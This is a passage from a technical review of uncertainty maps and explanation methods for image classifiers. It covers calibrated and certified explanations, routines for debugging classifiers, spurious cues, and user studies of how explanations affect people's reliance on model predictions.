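Mikriukov and colleagues suggest either skipping explanations for uncertain cases or using more computation on them. Skipping makes no sense for an uncertainty map, because it would discard the images the map is meant to explain. Using more computation, for instance by averaging over more runs, is the better option, but their experiments measure only the benefit of skipping.

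### Showing how far each pixel varies

Another option is to show how reliable the map is alongside the map itself. In *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation*, Roddan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a classifier ten times with dropout on and computed a heatmap each time. They display the average heatmap next to a "risk" map, which shows each pixel's standard deviation divided by its average. They advise surgeons to trust a highlighted area only where this ratio is low.

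Averaging improved the heatmaps' combined quality score. With Grad-CAM and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the score rose from 67.9 to 72.4, and the time per map rose from 11 to 25 milliseconds. On microscope images of brain tumours, the gain ranged from 1 point with ResNet-18 to 19 points with MobileNetV2. Score-CAM, which already averages over many altered pictures, didn't improve.

These scores test the average heatmap, not the risk map. Dividing the standard deviation by the average is enough to produce much of the overlap between low risk and bright areas, which the researchers take as a sign of precision. If every pixel had a standard deviation of 0.1, one with an average of 0.8 would have a risk of 0.125 and one with an average of 0.1 would have a risk of 1. Comparing pixels of similar brightness would be more informative.

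A risk map of this kind can't check a covariance map, because both come from almost the same quantity, the variation between runs. To measure how reliable the uncertainty map is, a developer has to produce the entire map several times, each from a fresh set of runs, and see how much the maps differ.

### Calibrating a region to preserve the answer

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, attach a probability to a region instead of a variation to each pixel. They use conformal prediction, which turns past results into a threshold with a chosen error rate. The procedure is as follows:

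1. For each picture in a calibration set, find the highest heatmap threshold at which the pixels above it are enough for the original label, with everything else replaced by a neutral value.
2. Choose a common threshold low enough for 95 percent of those pictures.
3. For a new picture, display the pixels above the common threshold.

The displayed region should then preserve the label at least 95 percent of the time, provided new pictures come from the same source as the calibration set. A poor heatmap doesn't weaken this guarantee, but it makes the region larger. The most compact version uses whole segments and rescaled heatmaps. On a set of ten animals, its average region covered 27 percent of the picture with heatmaps from FastSHAP, a network trained to estimate Shapley values quickly, and 94 percent with heatmaps from KernelSHAP. Keeping nearly the whole picture will preserve the label,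 so the size of the region is the useful result.

In practice, the guarantee didn't always hold. At a nominal 95 percent, this version preserved the label for 90 to 97 percent of pictures, and versions that chose individual pixels fell below 80 percent in some cases. These figures exclude a dataset of playing cards because its row in the results repeats numbers from a table about something else. One likely reason for the shortfall is that the proof assumes adding pixels never undoes a match. But a classifier might label a bird "Cardinal" from its crest alone and "Summer Tanager" from its crest and bill together.

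The method certifies regions that preserve the predicted label, not regions that cause uncertainty. The developer might be able to adapt it by looking for the smallest region whose blurring brings the uncertainty below a limit, and calibrating the region's size in the same way. The calibration pictures should then be uncertain ones too, because the success rate could be 95 percent over all pictures but much lower among the difficult ones.

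### Certifying individual pixels

The strictest approach, described in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025), computes heatmaps for 100 noisy copies of a picture and records which pixels are in, say, the top 30 percent each time. If a statistical test shows that a pixel belongs there with a probability above 0.75, the method certifies it as important. It certifies unimportant pixels in the same way and marks the rest in grey to show that they have no guarantee.

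The certificate covers every change to the picture up to a length of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\tau$ is the required probability of 0.75 and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Within that distance, certified pixels keep their status with 99.9 percent confidence. The guarantee applies to the combined result from the noisy copies and not to the original heatmap, so the combined result is what the developer should display.

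A length of 0.10 is tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading it evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture changes each value by less than a tenth of one step in an ordinary image file. The certificate protects against deliberate, invisible tampering, but shifting a photograph by one pixel would usually change it by much more than 0.10.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 heatmap methods on five ImageNet classifiers. At full resolution, the maps with the most certified pixels came from layer-wise relevance propagation and from RISE, which hides many random parts of the picture and averages the effects. Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input had almost no certified pixels.

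A pixel certified as important for a class can still be in the wrong part of the image. Researchers tested for this by joining four pictures into a grid and checking whether the pixels certified for one class lay in that class's quarter. On ResNet-18, plain gradients at the network's last layer had very high certification rates, but their certified pixels fell in the correct quarter no more often than chance. The gradients produced nearly the same grid pattern for every picture, and a map like that passes a stability check because it hardly depends on the input.

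The method works with any program that gives each pixel a number, so it could certify an uncertainty map, but this would take considerable computation. A covariance map from five networks needs five heatmaps, so 100 noisy copies would need 500, which would take about six seconds at the Grad-CAM speed that Roddan and colleagues measured. Anani and colleagues used 100 pictures that the classifiers recognised with high confidence. If explanations of uncertain photographs are as unstable as the results on tables suggest, much more of the map would be grey.

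## Using the displays to find and repair faults in a classifier

One uncertain image is rarely worth retraining a network for, but fifty that are uncertain for the same reason might be. A developer can look for such groups with this routine:

1. Run the classifier on new images from its intended use, and collect those with the highest uncertainty scores.
2. Compute a display for each of them, and group the images by what the displays mark.
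3. Name a suspected cause for each group, and check it cheaply.
4. Apply the remedy for that cause.
5. Retrain, then measure accuracy and uncertainty on images that played no part in the earlier steps. A second network retrained on the same number of random images shows how much of the gain comes from extra training alone.

| What the group has in common | Suspected cause | Cheap check | Remedy |
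|---|---|---|---|
| The displays mark the same unusual object or view | Missing data | Search the training set for it | Collect and label more such images |
| The same two classes compete over the same part | Classes that share features | Ask an expert to tell them apart from the image alone | Get images that show a distinguishing part, or merge the classes |
| Blur, glare or static | Noise | Look at the images | Discard or retake them |
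| Ordinary images that resemble training images with conflicting labels | Wrong labels | Relabel a sample | Correct the labels |

Schiller and colleagues warn that an unfaithful map can misdirect data collection, so the map should pass its checks before the second step. The experiments below each test one or two steps, and none follows the whole routine on a fault the researchers hadn't planted.

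### Grouping uncertain images by concept

Sorting hundreds of heatmaps by eye is slow, and a bright patch on a dog's head doesn't show whether the fur or the ears matter. Roberts and colleagues automate the grouping with concepts, which are visual patterns that recur across many images. Their method has four steps:

1. Classify each image and compute its uncertainty score.
2. Fit two bell curves to the scores. The curve with the higher average represents the uncertain images, and each image gets a probability of belonging to it. If the curves had equal spreads and averages of 0.2 and 1.4 bits, an image at 0.8 bits would get a probability of 0.5.
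3. Cut the images into patches, pass the patches through a pretrained network, and find a small set of patterns that can rebuild the network's activations. Do this separately for the certain and the uncertain images, which gives two lists of concepts.
4. Vary the amount of each concept in an image, and measure how much of the resulting change in the probability from step 2 is due to that concept, alone or combined with others. Averaging over a group of images ranks its concepts.

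The third step uses non-negative matrix factorisation:

$$A \approx W V^{\top}, \qquad W \ge 0,\; V \ge 0$$

Each row of $A$ holds one patch's activations, each column of $V$ is a concept, and $W$ holds the amount of each concept in each patch. Since no amount can be negative, concepts can only be added together, not subtracted. For example, a patch might be 0.7 of "wolf fur" plus 0.2 of "snow". The method doesn't name the concepts it finds, so a person has to look at example patches to work out what each concept represents.

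The first test measured whether concepts help a system decide which images to refuse. Each of the 20 runs used 1,000 images, 40 percent of them from classes unfamiliar to the network. The concept-only strategy found the strongest concept in each image and rejected images starting with those whose strongest concept ranked highest among the uncertain concepts. The weighted strategy took the probability from step 2 and made it negative if the strongest concept came from the certain list.

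The weighted strategy had the best accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all rejection rates. Roberts and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million against plain entropy. With 20 runs, their test can produce a value that small only if the weighted strategy won every run, but the p-value doesn't show how large the advantage was. The concept-only strategy was better than plain uncertainty at medium rejection rates but worse at high ones, probably because it ignores how uncertain the classifier is about each image. Once the system had rejected about a fifth of the images, both strategies removed more of the unfamiliar ones than plain uncertainty did.

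As described, the weighted strategy puts images that have a concept classed as certain in the wrong order. It switches the sign of their probabilities, so an image with a probability of 0.1 scores −0.1 and one with 0.9 scores −0.9. The system rejects the highest scores first, so it rejects the first image before the second, even though the first is more certain. Subtracting 1 from the probability instead would keep the right order.

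The second test is closer to debugging. A developer who wants to retrain a classifier on uncertain images should keep those that show something new and discard those that are only damaged. The researchers took 1,000 dog photographs, damaged a tenth of them with noise or blur, and added 150 images from unfamiliar classes. They measured how well each method kept the informative images and filtered out the damaged ones.

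| Ranking of the images | Average score over six kinds of damage (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 79.9 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 79.9 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 78.5 |
| Importance of the noise concepts | 86.1 |
| Amount of the noise concepts | 88.4 |

The concept methods' lead over plain uncertainty depended on the type of damage. With wave-like distortion, epistemic uncertainty scored 87.8, almost as high as the concept methods' 88.3. With Gaussian noise, it scored only 70.8, compared with 88.8 for the amount of the noise concepts. Roberts and colleagues suspect that the simple amounts scored higher than the importance scores because varying a concept hardly changes an image's uncertainty when it is already very high.

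The routine calls for a person to look at the concepts and pick out those that represent noise, but in this test a logistic regression trained to recognise noise did so instead. This favours the concept methods over the plain uncertainty scores, which were used without such a regression. A fairer baseline would be the same logistic regression applied to the network's ordinary activations. The experiment also only sorts images, and does not show that a network retrained on the selected ones becomes more accurate.

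Roberts and colleagues measured only one repair, to a language model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies. The model had an uncertain concept for "physician" that correlated with gender. Removing the concept improved a standard measure of fairness by 0.0027, whereas correcting every false "physician" prediction would have improved it by 0.0069.

### Adding the missing pictures

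In Bley and colleagues' experiment on celebrity faces, the covariance maps pointed to the eyeglasses or hats missing from the training data. They then trained the ensembles further on the omitted pictures, after which the ensembles were slightly more accurate at classifying faces as male or female.

| Item left out of training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 97.9 percent | 98.2 percent |
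| Hats | 98.0 percent | 98.3 percent |

A gain of 0.3 points on the 30,000 test pictures means about 90 more correct answers, or roughly one in seven errors removed. The gain on the affected faces could be much larger. It would be 6 points if one picture in twenty showed eyeglasses and the whole gain came from those pictures.

The experiment shows that a map can point to a gap in the training data and that filling the gap helps. It doesn't show that a developer could find an unknown gap this way, because the researchers knew what was missing. They also examined the 100 pictures with the missing item whose uncertainty fell most after the repair, and a developer can't select those pictures before making the repair. A blind test in which one person removes a feature and another tries to identify it from the maps would be more convincing. The reported accuracies don't include an ensemble trained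 further on other pictures, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

### Collecting images or cleaning labels

More images are a poor remedy if the existing labels are wrong. An ensemble's disagreement can't settle which problem the developer has, since both scarce data and noisy labels can make its members disagree. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, separate the two by estimating the variance of a prediction in two ways. Both estimates ask how much the prediction would change if the training data had been different:

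- **Ho** assumes that the labels are equally noisy everywhere. It is high where training images are scarce.
- **HeC3** measures the effect of leaving out each training image in turn. It is high where images are scarce, and also where the labels contradict one another.

The simplest case shows why comparing them works. Suppose a model predicts the average label of each group of similar images, where a label can be any number from 0 to 1. For a group of $n$ images, the two estimates are

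$$\text{Ho} = \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \text{HeC3} = \frac{s^2}{n}\left(\frac{n}{n-1}\right)^2$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the average squared error over the whole training set and $s^2$ is the average within the group. In this invented example, $\hat\sigma^2$ is 0.04.

| Group | Images | Squared error in the group | Ho | HeC3 | HeC3 divided by Ho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, clean labels | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.3 |
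| Common, random labels | 100 | 0.25 | 0.0004 | 0.0026 | 6.4 |
| Scarce | 4 | 0.04 | 0.0100 | 0.0178 | 1.8 |

The developer should clean the labels if HeC3 is high and Ho is low, and collect more images if both are high. For a neural network, Nodet and George apply the same idea to the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, using an approximation to keep the matrices manageable.

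They tested this on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They merged the original classes into two, removed one original class from the training data and gave another random labels. In one run, for example, they removed the bags and gave the trousers random labels. Dividing HeC3 by Ho identified the randomly labelled class almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on digits and 0.99 on clothing, where guessing would score 0.5. The missing class was harder to find. Ho scored 0.80 on digits and 0.69 on clothing, and the clothing score varied widely between runs.

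They also cleaned the labels and continued training, and the comparison of the two estimates predicted which wrong answers would become right with scores of 0.91 and 0.94. When they added data, the best scores were 0.81 and 0.70. A developer can therefore be more confident in a recommendation to clean the labels than in one to collect more images, at least on pictures this simple.

The method needs only one trained network and takes minutes, whereas an ensemble can take hours. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, HeC3 detected errors almost as well as an ensemble of ten networks (0.86 against 0.88). It gives a cause for each image but doesn't show which region is responsible. One could use the two estimates to choose the remedy and an uncertainty map to show which object to photograph, but nobody seems to have tested this combination.

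A second result gives another reason not to collect images just because an ensemble disagrees. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained ensembles on many randomly reweighted versions of the same training set. This let them separate disagreement caused by the choice of training data from disagreement caused by random starting points and the order of the images. An ordinary ensemble varies only the starting points and the order. On CIFAR-10, the part due to the data was only 0.21 times as large as the part due to training randomness. The ratio was 0.50 on ImageNet and 0.55 on photographs of skin lesions. Jain and Bates therefore suggest that training more networks may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would.

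That advice probably goes too far for a group of images that share a feature missing from the training set. Reweighting shows how much predictions depend on the weight given to each existing image, but it can't show what would happen if images with eyeglasses were added for the first time. In the celebrity experiment, the networks did disagree less after the missing pictures were added. Searching the training set is still the easiest way to check for such a gap.

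### Confident errors never enter the routine

The routine starts with uncertain images, so the developer never sees wrong answers with low uncertainty scores. *ShiftGuard* (2026) illustrates how many errors the routine can miss. On 1,000 images, its classifier had an average confidence of 98.1 percent but an accuracy of 92.4 percent. The simplest remedy is to label a random sample of confident predictions and count which classes the network confuses. For this classifier, the two largest confusions were dogs labelled as cats (67 images) and cats labelled as dogs (66), and the next largest had 28.

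Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, use the activations just before the final step to look for confident errors. The kind of vision transformer they tested summarises each image in 768 numbers. For any given image, moving those numbers slightly in one particular direction changes the top probability, but moving them slightly in any of the 767 directions perpendicular to it does not. An image can therefore be unusual in many ways without lowering the network's confidence.

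The CANARY detector discards the 512 directions in which training images vary most, because the top probability already reflects most of the information in them. In the remaining directions, it measures how far an image is from correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It combines this distance with the top probability.

In 382 of 385 tests with altered or unusual images, CANARY ranked errors at least as well as the top probability did, but the improvements were small. The average chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one rose from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for the weakest of three networks described in detail and from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for the strongest. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class. *ShiftGuard* used a simpler distance, measured from the centre of the predicted class, but adding it to confidence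 made error detection worse. This fits Shin and Kim's finding that most such distances repeat information already in the top probability.

Unfamiliar classes cause the same problem. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) adds a separate check for images that a classifier accepts with high confidence although their class isn't one of its labels. The check rejected 375 of 388 such images of aircraft but only 189 of 281 such images of birds from CUB200.

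These detectors produce scores rather than displays. A developer could see which part of an image is unusual by computing an attribution map for CANARY's distance, much as one can for an uncertainty score. Shin and Kim don't test this.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Many confident errors come from spurious cues, features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. A network might learn to recognise arthritis by a hospital's tag on the X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found that explanations are less reliable at exposing such cues than their reputation suggests, and work mainly when the user already suspects the cue.

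Researchers planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of training images, which included X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as defective if adding the cue made it assign more than 85 percent of other images to that class, and as sound if the figure was below 10 percent. They could then compare explanations from both kinds of network.

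When the tag was in the picture, heatmaps from the defective networks marked it fairly well. On hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps from sound networks also marked the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it. No heatmap method reliably revealed the blurred background.

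A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. For these X-rays, the maps from the defective and sound networks had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the four heatmap methods. The researchers conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem, although by their own scale these values mean only weak similarity. Two sound networks would also give somewhat different maps, and the main results don't include such a pair to show how much of the difference comes from the defect. In practice, the developer has only one network and no sound one to compare it with.

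The same researchers asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. Some of them received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Defective network, no warning | Defective network, warning |
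|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less willing to recommend the defective network, but their average rating fell only to the middle of the scale. The only group that rejected the network had both a warning and the concept test, which measures how strongly a class depends on a pattern that the user supplies. The test can't reveal dependence on a pattern that no user has thought to supply.

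All these explanations were of predictions. Uncertainty displays may do worse, because a hospital tag makes a defective network more confident and so keeps the X-ray out of the uncertain group. They could help if the tag suggests one class and the bones suggest another, making the network uncertain. But if the training and test images all come from the same hospitals, the developer may never see such an image.

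*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. But a person still has to notice the information in an explanation. *DEXTER* (2025) tries to make cues easier to notice by explaining a whole class at once, in pictures and words. For one network's "dog sled" class, none of the five most important features included a sled. A developer might then suspect that the network ignores the sled, and could test this with photographs of sleds without dogs, for instance.

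### Relabelling counterfactual pictures

A different repair lets a person correct the network without knowing which cue it relies on. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that sorts microscope images of ovarian follicles into early and growing ones. The network should use the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are usually bigger, and size alone gives the right answer for 82 percent of the 1,507 images. A heatmap would mark the follicle whether the network used the cell layers or the follicle's size.

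Their method exposes the difference by changing the picture:

1. Use a diffusion model to alter each training image until the network assigns it to the other class.
2. Show the original and the altered image to a "teacher", who judges whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the altered image to the training set with its original label. A follicle that has grown but gained no cells is still an early follicle.
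4. Retrain and repeat. Keep the version of the network whose altered images the teacher accepts most often.

Ordinary test accuracy is a poor measure for the last step because the test images may contain the same cue. Bender and colleagues therefore report accuracy averaged equally over the four combinations of class and cue.

| Task | Misleading cue | Before | After | Best of five other methods |
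|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1 | 94.5 | 78.6 |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7 | 79.1 | 77.5 |
| Tumour tissue | Hospital | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Follicle stage | Follicle size | 65.9 | 83.9 | 79.8 |

The gains are large, even though the rival methods were given information about which images contained the cue. But in most experiments the teacher was another network, trained on data without the artificial link between cue and class. A developer with such data could use that network instead of repairing the classifier. Human teachers took part only in the task with the squares, where they also improved the classifier. When a teacher answered at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, so the improvement depends on the teacher's judgements and not just on the extra images.

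The method also depends heavily on the image generator. On tumour tissue, the three other generators the researchers tried left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. So far, they have demonstrated the repair with an artificial teacher and a good generator. They have proposed, but not yet demonstrated, repair by medical experts on real images.

Bender and colleagues note that people can't practically judge thousands of image pairs. Showing them only the most uncertain images would reduce the work but would miss the confident errors that this method, unlike the routine, can find.

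## Testing the displays with people

A display can describe a classifier accurately and still not help anyone use it. Studies with people can show whether it helps, but they measure four different things:

- Recognition is whether people find a marked region ambiguous between the same classes as the algorithm does.
- Prediction is whether people can tell what the classifier will do with a new picture.
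- Learning is whether people get better at the task and stay better once the display is gone.
- Reliance is whether people follow the classifier when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A person who does both has calibrated reliance.

Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, a radiologist might agree that a shadow could be emphysema or fibrosis and still accept the wrong label. Reliance matters most for a hospital deciding whether to install such a display.

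### Recognising the ambiguity

Wang and Vasconcelos tested the insecurities their algorithm found on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw one region of a photograph next to sample pictures of five classes, and picked the two classes the region most likely belonged to. The five classes included the pair that the algorithm had found. For comparison, workers also saw randomly cropped regions of the same size.

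| | Insecurities | Random crops |
|---|---|---|
| Workers picked the algorithm's pair | 51.9 percent | 26.3 percent |
| Workers agreed with one another on that pair | 59.4 percent | 33.7 percent |
| Workers answered "Don't know" | about 12 percent | about 12 percent |

Five classes make ten pairs, so a random guess is right 10 percent of the time. Workers matched the algorithm about twice as often on insecurities as on random crops. The 51.9 percent is also close to the rate at which workers agreed with one another, which is about as well as an algorithm could be expected to do.

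Workers also did well with the random crops, choosing the right pair more than twice as often as they would have by guessing. One likely reason, as in the automatic tests, is that the two species in a pair tend to look alike. If the other three species looked less like the bird in the picture, a worker could find the right pair from almost any patch of plumage.

Random crops can miss the bird, which makes it hard to tell how much the region's location on the bird matters. Suppose it didn't matter, so that workers matched the algorithm 51.9 percent of the time on any crop that showed part of the bird and 10 percent of the time on pure background. The random crops would then reach 26.3 percent if 39 percent of them showed the bird. The equal rates of "Don't know" count against this explanation, because people who see only a patch of sky would presumably give that answer more often. Taking the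 random crops only from the bird would settle the question.

The 2019 paper calls the experiment preliminary. Wang and Vasconcelos repeated the figures in 2023 after changing how the algorithm chooses its pairs, so the figures presumably describe the older version. Neither account gives the number of workers or regions. The experiment is decent evidence that insecurities look ambiguous to people, but the workers never had to decide whether a label was right.

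### Predicting what the classifier will do

CLUE explains an uncertain prediction by showing a similar input on which the model is confident. Its developers ran their main study on tables of law school and criminal records, with 40 graduate students in machine learning. In each question, the students saw one case on which the model was uncertain and one on which it was certain, then judged whether the model would be certain about a third case. Four groups of ten answered 18 questions each. The groups differed only in where the certain example came from.

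| Source of the certain example | Correct, all questions | Correct when the model was certain | Correct when the model was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2 percent | 71.0 percent | 96.3 percent |
| Chosen by another person | 62.2 percent | 38.0 percent | 92.5 percent |
| Chosen at random | 61.7 percent | 31.0 percent | 100 percent |
| Single gradient step | 52.8 percent | 20.9 percent | 92.5 percent |

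Nearly all of CLUE's advantage comes from the cases on which the model was certain, because the other groups mostly answered "uncertain" regardless of whether the model was. Judging by the percentages, the model was certain about 10 of the 18 cases, so a person who always answered "certain" would have scored 55.6 percent, more than the group with the gradient step. A bad explanation of uncertainty can thus be worse than none. The developers report p-values below 0.0001, but their test assumes independent answers, and the 180 answers in each group came from only ten people.

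A second, smaller study used images. The developers kept only the fours, sevens and nines from MNIST. They removed 520 sevens from the training data, those with a dash across the stem and their closest lookalikes, and did the same for fours with a closed top. The retrained network was uncertain about such digits. Ten graduate students then saw five example digits, each with a note on whether the network was uncertain about it. The five students who also saw CLUE's altered version of each uncertain digit correctly predicted the network's uncertainty on 88 percent of new digits, compared with 67 percent for the other five.

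This is the most direct comparison so far between a visual explanation of uncertainty and the uncertainty label alone. The difference between the groups is about two questions out of ten per person, and with five people in a group, a couple of unusually able participants could account for much of it. The planted gaps were also easy to describe in words, unlike most gaps in a real training set.

A larger test covered structured attention graphs, which show how the classifier's confidence changes as parts of a picture disappear. Sixty students in three groups looked at ten photographs with either a graph or one of two kinds of heatmap, and chose which of two partly covered versions of each photograph would keep the higher confidence. They averaged 8.6 correct answers out of ten with the graphs, 5.4 with a heatmap method called I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM. Guessing would average 5, so the heatmaps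 barely helped.

The people with graphs were also more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, while the people with heatmaps were about equally confident in both. However, the people with graphs needed more time. Another 40 students tried reduced versions of the display. Scores fell when the developers removed either the graph or a feature that highlighted the matching parts of the graph when a participant clicked on an answer. Students who had the graph without this feature still scored higher than people with either heatmap.

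The task suited the graphs unusually well because a graph lists the classifier's confidence for many partly covered pictures, and the questions were about such pictures. A participant could often look up something close to the answer. This is useful for a developer who wants to know what the classifier responds to, but it doesn't show that the graphs help people notice a wrong label.

### Learning to tell the classes apart

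Wang and Vasconcelos used their class-against-class maps, which highlight what separates one species from another, to teach people two warblers that colour alone doesn't distinguish. Every learner answered "Don't know" in a first test of 20 pictures. The learners then studied ten pairs of birds with the distinguishing regions lit and the rest darkened. They were right 95 percent of the time in a final test of 20 pictures without any help. People who studied fully lit pictures scored 77 percent, and people who studied randomly lit regions, without knowing they were random, scored 60 percent.

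The fully lit pictures are the more informative comparison, because random regions hide most of the bird and may hide the part that distinguishes the two species. The maps' advantage over the fully lit pictures is 18 points, or between three and four questions out of 20. That is a large effect, but it comes from a single pair of species, and the paper doesn't report how many people took part. An arrow pointing to the distinguishing part, as in a field guide, might have taught people just as well.

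A much larger study, *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024), found no lasting benefit. Its 1,200 participants sorted photographs of three similar species of wild bee, labelling ten alone, ten with help from a network, and ten alone again. One group of 200 saw only the network's prediction, and a second also saw its confidence. The other four groups saw the prediction, the confidence and an explanation made up of either visual concepts or similar training pictures. In all six groups, accuracy rose while the help was available and then fell back to about where it had started.

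Several differences could explain why the bee results did not match the warbler results. The bee participants received hints that were sometimes wrong, and their explanations supported one species instead of contrasting two. They also earned only a few cents per set of tasks and may have been tired by the third round. Correct labels and a direct contrast between species seem the most likely reasons, but no study has varied them separately. Like the bee participants, people who use an uncertainty display at work are not told whether the model was right.

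### Relying on the model at the right times

Measuring reliance requires knowing how often people accept a classifier's right predictions and how often they accept its wrong ones. Suppose a classifier with two classes is right on 80 of 100 pictures.

| Display | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty score only | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |
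| Score and map | 64 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 |

Compared with the score alone, the map makes people follow fewer wrong predictions but overrule eight more right ones. They end up with fewer correct decisions than with the score alone, and fewer than the 80 they would get by always following the classifier. In a study that used only wrong predictions, the map would look like a success.

Only one small study has tested reliance on an uncertainty map, as opposed to an ordinary heatmap. It tested egRUE, a method that marks the parts of a picture that are both important to the prediction and hard to reconstruct. Wang and colleagues showed five medical experts nine pictures of blood cells. The network had labelled three correctly with low uncertainty, three wrongly with high uncertainty and three wrongly with low uncertainty. For each picture, the experts first saw the prediction and the uncertainty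 score, and rated how far they agreed with the prediction. They then saw the map and reported whether it had raised, lowered or not changed their confidence in the prediction.

When the experts saw only the score, they agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that a score isn't enough to prevent overreliance. That seems right, but every group saw the score, so we can't tell from the study whether it reduced agreement at all. The 12 responses also include both errors that the score flagged and errors that it missed. Even if all 30 responses were independent, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 25 and 58 percent.

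The maps helped where the score was already informative. They tended to raise the experts' confidence in the correct predictions and lower it in the wrong ones with high uncertainty. Their effect was mixed when the classifier was confident but wrong. In four of the 15 responses to these cases, the map made an expert more confident in the wrong label, and all four experts said this was because the map matched their own sources of doubt.

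The experts took a sensible map as a sign that the model had examined the cell properly, so they trusted its answer more. This is a cause for concern, though Wang and colleagues treat it as reassuring. A map can mark exactly the right part of a cell even when the label is wrong, so an accurate uncertainty map could make a confident error more persuasive.

The study also lacked a fourth kind of case, correct predictions with high uncertainty. Without these, a map that lowered confidence whenever the uncertainty score was high would look just as good. The experts reported changes in confidence but didn't make a new decision, so the study doesn't show whether any diagnosis would have changed.

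### What larger studies of ordinary explanations add

A larger study supports the worry about persuasive explanations. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students examine 80 chest X-rays each. For every X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participants judged whether it was present. They saw 20 with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers chose the cases so that the suggestion was right 70 percent of the time. They registered their plan in advance and used pilot studies to estimate how many participants they needed.

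Averaged over all cases, the four conditions didn't differ significantly. When the suggestion was wrong, people with only the written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than people with only the heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, and a highly rated written explanation made people 10.1 percent more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion than no explanation did. This is similar to what happened with the four egRUE responses, where the explanation was also sensible but the label was not.

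Explanations helped when their quality matched the suggestion's, with a good explanation for a right answer or a poor one for a wrong answer. In those cases, text and heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. When the quality didn't match, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. A hospital can't show only the matching explanations because it would need to know the right answer first, so the overall average, which showed no significant difference, better indicates the results it would get.

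The bee study also measured agreement with the network's wrong predictions.

| What participants saw | Agreement with wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 47.3 percent |
| Prediction and confidence | 52.3 percent |
| The same, with concepts (CoProNN) | 47.7 percent |
| The same, with concepts (TCAV) | 45.3 percent |
| The same, with similar pictures (Gradient Similarity) | 63.0 percent |
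| The same, with similar pictures (Representer Points) | 69.1 percent |

Chiaburu and colleagues write that people copied the model more often when they saw explanations, even when the model was wrong. Their figures support this only for the two displays of similar pictures. All four explanation groups also saw the model's confidence, so the fair comparison is with the group that saw the confidence without an explanation. People who saw the concept displays copied the model slightly less often than that group. Overall accuracy with the model's help was about the same in all six groups, so none of the explanations improved accuracy over showing the prediction alone.

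Some of this agreement would occur even if people didn't rely on the network. People who worked alone chose the same label as the network for 57 percent of all pictures, compared with 72 percent when they could see its answer. A person may mistake a bee for the same wrong species as the network does. To find out how many wrong answers the display caused, a study has to collect people's unaided answers to the same pictures.

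Showing people similar pictures doesn't always do harm. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports that letting clinicians compare the AI's prediction with other images that have a similar label beat every other form of AI help in the study. In the bee study, the software chose the training pictures most similar to the photograph that had the same classification, so the display nearly always seemed to support the prediction. Deliberative explanations can show samples of both competing classes, which gives the viewer a reason to consider the alternative. Nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces agreement with wrong labels.

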